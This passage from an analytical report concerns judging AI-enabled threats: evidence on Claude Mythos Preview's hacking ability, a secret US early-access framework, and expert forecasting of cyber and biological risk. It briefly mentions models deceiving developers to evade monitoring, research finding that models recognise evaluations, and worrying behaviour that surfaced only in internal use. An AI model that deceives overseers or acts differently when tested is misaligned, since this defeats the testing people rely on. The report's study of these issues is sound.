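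However, the definition is narrow. As the legislature passed it, the law counts loss of control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into another company but hurt nobody might fall outside both categories, so a year with no reports would be weak evidence that the year was safe.

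A rising count of incidents can mislead too. Suppose developers report 20 incidents one year and 30 the next, while the number of tasks they give to agents doubles. The rate per task has fallen by a quarter. A hospital or ministry may care more about the total, but an analyst comparing the safety of two generations of agents needs the rate.

### Secret collection and open sources

Intelligence services do not publish how they collect intelligence on foreign AI programmes, so outsiders see at most the conclusions. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, with five public findings and a classified annex. One public finding is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The public part also includes a short annex on the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace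 Force.

Secret sources are most useful for learning about unreleased models and undisclosed plans. Anyone can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it may take an intercepted message to learn that a laboratory has a stronger model in reserve or that a military unit plans to use it. Such sources are less reliable about how good the model is, because a laboratory manager may exaggerate progress to superiors, and an analyst who reads the stolen memo will get the same exaggerated account. Readers of the House report should also remember that the committee was making a case, since its first recommendation is to build an American alternative to the Chinese models.

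Open sources are easier to check but often hard to interpret. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, counts the serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations made public. The count exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. The arrival of a powerful new model, Claude Mythos Preview, coincided with the rise and may explain it, but spending on the search for flaws also rose sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

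### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Over the following weeks, a company, a government institute, a senator and an outside research group described what the model could do, but their evidence varied widely in quality.

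Anthropic's own staff published the most detail. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. In one test, they asked it to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits. It succeeded 181 times, while the company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The researchers did not give the exact number of attempts, but the gap is probably too wide for the omission to matter.

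They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. This may be evidence of uplift, but they did not report how often such requests failed or how the same engineers would have done with Opus 4.6, both of which a trial would measure.

Outsiders could not check much of the account at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic had it in April and has not altered it since, but the hash cannot show that the flaw is serious.

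Anthropic hired outside experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That is reassuring, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that outsiders did not know how many false alarms the model produced before any filtering. The 198 reports cannot show this, because Anthropic had a second copy of the model screen out uninteresting findings and then sent the most severe ones to human reviewers. The company had better evidence for errors in how programs handle memory, because an automatic tool can confirm these without relying on anyone's judgement.

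The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had no product to sell, although it depended on Anthropic for access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

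Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible, by a standard calculation, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A more serious limit is that the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The test may also have understated the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on computing.

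AISI published results for a newer version in May. This version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) presented this as a model that had gained abilities within a month. According to Epoch AI, however, some early tests used a preliminary version, and Glasswing partners had received the stronger one on 7 April. If that is right, part of the apparent growth was due to which version the testers had. Analysts should record the exact version with every score.

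The most alarming statement came from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was probably in a position to know, because Government Executive (2026) had reported in May that the NSA had access to the model and that Rudd had briefed Warner and the committee's chairman on it.

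Yet the public has no written account of the test. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, which carries the story.

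Shashank Joshi of the *Economist*, who quoted Warner in an article, later wrote that "it would be a mistake to read that literally" and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* recounts how people on social media had by then turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Warner made the remark while arguing for compulsory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to describe the result in the most striking way.

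Epoch AI's review, published the same day as the hearing, combined about fifteen public tests into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measured the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI thought the model was very capable at finding flaws but could not tell how much better it was than its predecessors. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, the model reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools.

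An analyst should weigh this evidence claim by claim, because the same source can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The claim that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits deserves considerable confidence, since Anthropic's Firefox test, AISI's simulations and the public benchmarks all support it. Whether it was better at finding flaws is more doubtful, because the people using it were also searching harder than before.

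Warner's claim is about whether the model can defeat good defences, the question that matters most to a government, but it has the least public evidence behind it. It should not be dismissed, because he named his source and the unnamed official confirmed that a test took place. An analyst with the right clearance should ask the NSA for the test report and find out what access the testers started with, how much people helped the model, whether defenders noticed, and how long an ordinary team takes to do the same work. An analyst without clearance can fairly write that the model reportedly found flaws in classified systems within hours, but that the public record does not show how far it got into them.

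### Early access and the June 2026 order

AISI and the NSA could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic let them. President Trump tried to make early access more regular with an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

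Developers of such models can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government choose together. This period comes before the partners get access, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

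The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and they finished around 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, leaving other firms, researchers and American allies to guess what it contains. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people familiar with the framework said that it left out open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", one of its conditions for covering a model.

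Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the documents in August and sued in September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies may release products. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

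The government withheld the records but released a list of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes the seven-page framework, withheld partly on national security grounds, and 28 messages to AI laboratories naming partners cleared for early access to a model. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have been clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

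There is a reasonable case for keeping the test and threshold secret, since a developer that knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it. The case seems weaker for seven pages on procedure, and the order itself classifies only the testing process. Secrecy also hinders analysts outside the arrangement, who cannot tell whether a released model passed, was never submitted by its developer, or was outside the rules.

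Even the analysts inside have limited coverage. The order's benchmark concerns cyber operations, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but helps someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold. If Axios's sources are right about open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would also be outside the framework.

One public source of evidence may have narrowed. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, adds that CAISI would probably go on testing for the government's own use. Three weeks after the letter, CAISI and AISI published their results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Officials may have relented, or the instruction may not have covered Chinese models. If Chinese models are exempt, the American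 public will learn more about their weaknesses than about the dangers of American models.

### How good access can still mislead

A tester with full access can still get a false result if the model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test material from ordinary use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given one test example and one ordinary one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people. The models studied are now more than a year old. The result does not show that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but one that did would seem safer in testing than in ordinary use.

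Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes Anthropic's admission that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only when staff were using it internally, after a 24-hour review. The think tank concludes that control should depend more on staged release and live monitoring. An intelligence service can likewise ask developers for records of how a model behaves in use, as well as its test scores from before release.

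Analysts also tend to read too much into an absence of cases. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most extreme predictions, but attackers may need months to adopt a new tool, and investigators may not be able to tell when attackers have used one.

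Poor detection can make a finding of "no evidence" much weaker. Suppose investigators examine 300 randomly chosen break-ins and find no sign of AI in any of them. If they would always notice AI use, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of break-ins involved it. If they would notice it only one time in ten, they could be equally confident only that the share was below 10%. So before reporting "no evidence" of something, analysts should find out how likely investigators were to notice it if it was there.

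Analysts can mistake several reports of the same evidence for independent confirmation. Intelligence services call this circular reporting, and it contributed to their errors over Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser when a user directed it to. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats this as fact but replaces the condition about a user with the word "autonomously". A reader of both might think that CSIS had confirmed Anthropic's claim and gone further. Epoch AI's review is more careful, but it is only partly independent because some of its scores came from Anthropic and AISI.

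The remedy is to trace each report back to its original observer and count the observers. For Mythos Preview, they include Anthropic, AISI, the NSA and, easily overlooked, the organisations that ran it on their own software. A security executive at Cisco said that the model scanned code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Companies in Glasswing had reasons to be polite about a tool that Anthropic was helping them use. But they were checking code they knew well, and the lead maintainer of curl was free to say that he was unimpressed.

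## Turning evidence and expert judgement into an estimate

Analysts can rarely answer a minister's question about AI directly from the evidence. They may know how a model scored on a hacking test and which gangs have discussed the model online, while the minister wants to know how many hospital networks criminals will break into next year. Analysts therefore split the threat into steps, estimate each step from the relevant evidence, and multiply the estimates. Where there is little evidence for a step, they ask experts and combine the answers.

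### Breaking a threat into steps

An estimate for most deliberate attacks needs only four quantities: the number of actors who want to carry out the attack, the share of them who try in a given year, the share of attempts that succeed, and the harm each successful attack causes. For accidents with AI agents, the number of tasks companies give to agents can replace the first two quantities.

AI can change any of these numbers. It might help a violent movement recruit, which adds actors. It might also make an attack look easy enough for a group that had ruled it out to try, which adds attempts. Uplift studies mostly measure the effect on success, but AI might also increase the harm an attack does, for instance by letting one break-in spread to a hundred networks. Defenders use AI too, so some of the numbers may fall.

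Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups want to carry out a certain attack and each has a 5% chance of trying in any year, so there is one attempt a year on average. If 2% of attempts succeed, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If AI raises the success rate to 6%, this rises to 0.06 a year. If the groups also hear that the tool works and try twice as often, it rises to 0.12, or roughly one success every eight years.

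The expected number of successes in a year is higher than the probability of at least one success, and the gap widens as the expected number grows. If groups act independently, an expected 0.06 successes a year gives about a 5.8% chance of at least one. With 400 such groups, the expected number would be 1.2 and the chance about 70%.

Because the steps are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result. One step therefore matters more than another only when the analyst is less certain of its value. The table starts from the case with 0.06 expected successes and varies one input at a time, again with invented ranges.

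| Input | Range the evidence allows | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with intent | 15 to 25 | 0.045 to 0.075 |
| Chance that a group tries in a year | 2% to 10% | 0.024 to 0.12 |
| Success per attempt | 1% to 20% | 0.01 to 0.20 |

In this case the police already know the groups fairly well, and finding another one would barely change the estimate. A new test or a well-placed source would help most with the success rate. The total ranges from 0.003 successes a year (one in three centuries) with every input at its low end to 0.5 (one every two years) with every input at its high end. A paper that gave only the figure 0.06 would hide that range.

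A successful attack usually takes several stages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. Suppose a group has a 5% chance of growing a pathogen and a 90% chance of getting through each of three other stages. Its overall chance of success is about 3.6%. A model that made the three easier stages certain would raise that only to 5%, while one that raised the chance of growing the pathogen to 15% would triple it. A chatbot's effect on the threat can therefore depend more on which stages it helps with than on how many.

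### When the steps depend on each other

The multiplication works only if each number describes the cases that got through the previous step. Analysts often use averages for the whole population instead, which can make the estimate badly wrong.

If two of the same 20 groups are skilled and committed, with a 32% chance of trying and a 42% chance of succeeding, and the other 18 have a 2% chance of each, the averages are still 5% for trying and 6% for succeeding. But the expected number of successes is 0.276, more than four times the 0.06 that the averages give. Almost all the danger comes from the two skilled groups, because they are more likely both to try and to succeed. The remedy is to ask for the success rate among groups that try, which here is about 28%.

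A shared cause has a similar effect. If a criminal developer releases a capable tool, more groups will try in the same year, and a larger share of them will succeed. Suppose there is an even chance of such a release, and that it raises each group's chance of trying from 1% to 9% and its chance of succeeding if it tries from 1% to 11%. The averages are again 5% and 6%, but the expected number of successes is 0.1. Estimating the two futures separately and then weighting them by their probability is safer. For longer chains, analysts can draw a Bayesian network, a map of which factors influence which, with probabilities attached. *Individuals vs. BARD* describes software that a university team developed for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to help groups build such maps together.

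Splitting a question into parts also tends to raise the estimate, because the probabilities people give the parts usually add up to more than the probability they give the whole. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts earlier experiments in which students judged the chance of terrorism. Their estimates for attacks by al-Qaeda and for attacks by anyone else added up, on average, to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole. An analyst who lists eight ways AI could help an attacker, gives each a modest probability and adds them up may get too high a total for the same reason.

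Long chains can also make an estimate too low. If an analyst splits an attack into ten stages and, out of caution or optimism, lowers each probability by a tenth of its value, the estimated probability of the whole attack falls by nearly two-thirds. It therefore helps to also estimate that probability directly and find out why the two answers differ.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts and combining them. It is structured because ordinary meetings produce poor estimates. The most senior person often speaks first, others adjust what they were going to say, and the minutes record a shared view that few of them held beforehand.

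The organiser starts by choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject and their skill with probabilities, which do not always go together. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events. The more accurate forecasters knew more about politics, did better on reasoning tests, were more open-minded, spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more often. A sensible panel on AI and cyber attacks might include people who test AI models, people who investigate break-ins, and a few forecasters with good records but no special knowledge of either field.

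Each expert then privately gives a best guess, ideally with a range and reasons. The organiser shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses them. Discussion helps mainly by revealing misunderstandings and unshared evidence. An expert who said 30% may have read "attack" to include failed attempts, or may know of a case the others don't. Everyone then revises in private, so that nobody has to back down in public, and the organiser pools the second answers.

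Several established methods vary this pattern:

- Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. They exchange anonymous answers and written reasons over several rounds, which limits the influence of rank but makes misunderstandings slower to clear up.
- The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion with a facilitator between two private estimates. The experts do not have to agree at the end.
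- Roger Cooke's method, named after the mathematician who devised it, also asks questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts do not. Experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should get more weight, and those who do badly may get none.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a procedure close to IDEA. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), it recruited 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Participants forecast alone, discussed the questions within their own group, and could then revise their forecasts. The specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about the risk of biological catastrophe. A single pooled number would have concealed this disagreement between two well-informed groups.

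Experimental evidence supports letting experts talk to one another. Five university teams competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011. For *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned their participants to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. Seeing other people's forecasts improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it more. The teams had also been taught how to question one another and worked together for months, so the result may not apply to an afternoon's meeting in a ministry.

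### Combining the answers

Suppose four experts put the chance of a certain AI-enabled attack next year at 1%, 3%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 9.75%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 4%. A third rule converts each probability to odds, multiplies the four odds together, takes the fourth root and converts the result back to a probability. This geometric mean of odds gives about 4.9%. Choosing the mean instead of the median therefore more than doubles the estimate.

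The mean is defensible when any of the experts might be the one who understands the problem, and when the customer cares about expected harm. If there is a one in four chance that the 30% expert is right, the minister should want that estimate to count. But one expert who is careless or answers strategically can move the mean a long way. If the highest answer had been 80%, the mean would have been 22.25%.

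The median would still have been 4%, which makes it a good choice when the organiser suspects blunders or lobbying. But it would also have been 4% if the highest answer had been 6%, so it doesn't show how extreme that answer was, which may be the warning an intelligence service most needs.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who are all careful with probabilities and have seen different evidence. It gives very low answers a lot of weight. If the expert who said 1% had said 0.01%, the pooled estimate would have dropped from 4.9% to 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have changed. A single answer of zero makes the pooled estimate zero, so organisers who use this method should ask anyone who gives a tiny number to justify it.

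Weighting experts by performance can matter more than the choice of average. If the 30% expert did best on the test questions and received half the total weight, the weighted mean would be 16.5%. If that expert did badly enough to receive no weight, it would be 3%. This is a good reason to use Cooke's method when suitable test questions exist, and to distrust it when they do not. Accuracy about last year's ransomware figures is only weak evidence of good judgement about AI models that do not yet exist.

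The organiser should also work out each expert's overall estimate before averaging, because averaging each step separately can give a total that none of the experts believes. Suppose one expert thinks that groups have a 10% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if they try, and another thinks the reverse. Both put the overall chance at 0.1%. Averaging their answers at each step gives 5.5% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.3%, three times either expert's estimate.

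The organiser should choose the rule before seeing the answers. Otherwise, anyone who wants a frightening or soothing number could pick the rule that produces it. The customer should also get the full range of answers, from 1% to 30%, and the reason for the outlier.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

The best evidence that analysts can forecast comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and outside experts later recorded what had happened.

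In 94% of cases, the analysts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. On the study's figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 60% of the time. The analysts were also too cautious. For example, events they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes found that using a formula to push each forecast closer to 0% or 100% cut the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

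Some of this success may reflect which forecasts the study could score. About a sixth had no number because the analysts had used words such as "might", and about a fifth of the rest had unclear outcomes. The results were still good when the researchers added these forecasts back under pessimistic assumptions. A follow-up study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), again found good accuracy and too much caution, with no sign that easy topics explained the accuracy.

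A much larger study seems to show the opposite. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

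The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Canadian analysts made forecasts about regions they knew, and managers and colleagues had reviewed those forecasts. The NATO officials relied on intuition to answer 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects. An expert's first private estimate about AI is probably more like the survey answers, since few panel members have a long record of checked forecasts about AI. Spending two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the officials' scores, so organisers have good reason to include this step.

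The contrast also shows why a service should not use a correction derived from another group's forecasts. The Canadian formula moved underconfident forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, and applying it to the NATO officials' forecasts would have made them worse. It would turn the pooled 4.9% in the example above into about 0.15%. A service that wants to correct its analysts' numbers has to study its own analysts first, as Mandel and Barnes advise.

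The NATO survey also suggests that the wording of a question affects the estimate. Some officials had to judge how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Asking only "will criminals use AI to do this?" therefore probably pushes the estimate up. Splitting a panel between opposite wordings is an easy way to check for this.

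### What the tournaments showed

The IARPA tournament gives the best evidence on how to improve forecasts, because Mellers and colleagues assigned training and teams at random. They scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong), with an answer of 50% to a yes-or-no question scoring 0.5. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in the last. Superforecasters, whom the researchers had picked for their first-year results and put in teams together, averaged 0.25 and 0.07. About 45 minutes of training in probability also helped, but less.

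These questions stayed open for about three months on average, and none for much more than a year. For a question such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date, forecasters could look up how often leaders in trouble stay in office. Anyone estimating what AI will let criminals do in 2029 has much less evidence to work from, and will wait years to find out whether the estimate was accurate.

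The tournament also led to a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) re-examined the underlying study. The study compared an internal prediction market, where analysts traded on outcomes, with the best of many methods for pooling the public forecasters' answers. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. When the public forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Much of the advantage therefore came from the pooling method. This is encouraging for intelligence services, because they can change how they pool forecasts more easily than they can change their staff.

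It is still unclear whether such markets are more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. One study concluded that they were, after five analysts read the reports and inferred the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) showed that these inferred probabilities closely followed the analysts' own opinions. The analysts had given those opinions before reading the reports, and they were about as accurate as the market. The study therefore mostly compared the market with five individuals, not with the reports. A fair test would give the same clearly worded questions to analysts using each method.

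### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence services put more trust in structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to protect analysts from bias. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks how well each item fits each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

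ACH's scoring rule ignores the evidence in favour of each explanation, so it can rank a poorly supported explanation first. Suppose reported hospital break-ins have risen, and four pieces of evidence fit strongly with criminals' use of AI while one conflicts strongly with it. Another explanation is that hospitals have become better at reporting break-ins. Almost no evidence supports this, but only one item conflicts with it, and only weakly. ACH ranks better reporting first because the evidence against it is weaker.

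Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use it. Each analyst estimated the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. The correct probabilities could be calculated from the numbers supplied. The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than if they had answered 25% for every tribe, which would have been off by about 14 points.

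Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) looked more closely at the same analysts' notes in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* and found part of what went wrong. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use it. ACH has no step that calls for such background rates. Nine analysts in the ACH group and eight in the other group picked the most likely tribe, which is little better than guessing.

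Simple arithmetic worked much better. Most analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's answers to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging all 50 people's adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%, and most of the gain from averaging came with the first two or three people. Some of that gain would occur even with random answers, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random answers.

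This was an artificial puzzle for analysts with little experience and half a day's training in ACH. In real cases the probabilities aren't supplied, and writing down the alternatives may help an analyst who would otherwise consider only one. The people using ACH were also much better at telling which facts were informative, though this did not make their estimates more accurate. But *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports a later experiment, which again found that neither ACH nor a rival method based on probability theory improved accuracy or helped people deal with overlapping evidence. That is a serious drawback for work on AI, because so many reports go back to the same few companies and test results.

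*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) criticises services for adopting these techniques largely on the word of respected insiders. Some of the techniques may do harm. On the present evidence, an analyst can reasonably use ACH as a checklist of explanations but should not take probabilities from the grid. A quicker method with better support is to get two colleagues to estimate independently, then to check that the numbers add up and average them.

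### Forecasting AI-enabled biological risk

The fullest attempt to apply expert elicitation to an AI threat is a 2025 study, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

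The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

The median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, which is some evidence that the risk is now 1.5%. But the experts were very wrong about when AI would pass, so they may also have been wrong about what passing would mean. An expert who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured systems that were much more capable in general.

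The experts also thought that safeguards could undo most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept the leading models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Anyone can now download a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the 0.4% forecast assumes tighter control of models than exists today.

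In a 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the unpublished results of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the core tasks, as would 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

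Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. This ranking is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and one trial to predict.

The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. An analyst who knew only about the first error might have concluded that experts always underestimate AI's progress and adjusted every forecast upwards, which would have made the estimate for the laboratory step in mid-2025 worse.

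### Can anyone be an expert on something that has never happened?

Critics of these forecasts argue that expertise comes from practice with feedback, and that nobody has had any practice with AI-enabled epidemics. On this view, the 0.3% is a guess that looks like a measurement. The spread of the forecasts gives this view some support, since the middle half of the answers in the 2026 survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

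Events will not settle the matter soon either. A year without such an epidemic in 2028 is almost as likely if the risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%. By a standard calculation, it would take about 90 years without one to triple the odds that the lower figure is right rather than the higher one.

Experts can judge the individual steps that make up a threat, and those judgements can be checked against events, even when nobody can check an estimate of the whole threat. The Active Site trial had no precedent, but people predicted its results and found out within months who had been closest. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also became less scattered, but some of the agreement may have been conformity, because they had also seen one another's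 answers.

New events also tend to have familiar parts. COVID-19 was a new disease, yet *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* suggests that practised forecasters with no medical training beat specialists in infectious disease modelling on several questions about it. Careful comparison with past cases can also help. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research in which experts who listed similar cases and rated how similar they were predicted decisions in eight conflicts correctly 46% of the time, up from 32%. For AI, an analyst might ask how quickly criminals took up earlier hacking tools after their release.

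But forecasters who do well on one step will not necessarily do well on the others. Someone who can predict how novices will do in a laboratory may know little about how many people want to start an epidemic. The 15 people who best predicted the trial put the risk in 2028 at 0.18%, close to everyone else's 0.3%, so their skill on the first question did little to settle the second. A list of steps can also omit the route that the harm actually takes. A list that began with hostile groups would have left out the break-in at Hugging Face.

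Analysts should therefore say which of their steps rest on evidence somebody has checked, which rest on the judgement of experts with a record on similar questions, and which rest on opinion alone. In the biological case, a trial has now tested laboratory skill, but there is very little evidence on how many people have the intent. If the value for an unsupported step could plausibly be a hundred times larger or smaller, the final estimate could be too, however carefully the panel pooled its answers.

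## Assessing threats whose probability cannot be estimated

Experts will give a probability for almost anything if asked, but some of those probabilities depend on estimates that nobody can check, such as how many people want to start an epidemic. An analyst then has to decide whether to give the customer the number and, if not, what to offer instead. The main alternatives are ranges, scenarios, a search for weak assumptions in existing plans, and a search for policies that work tolerably in very different futures. Analysts can then watch indicators to see which of those futures is arriving.

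### When one number misleads

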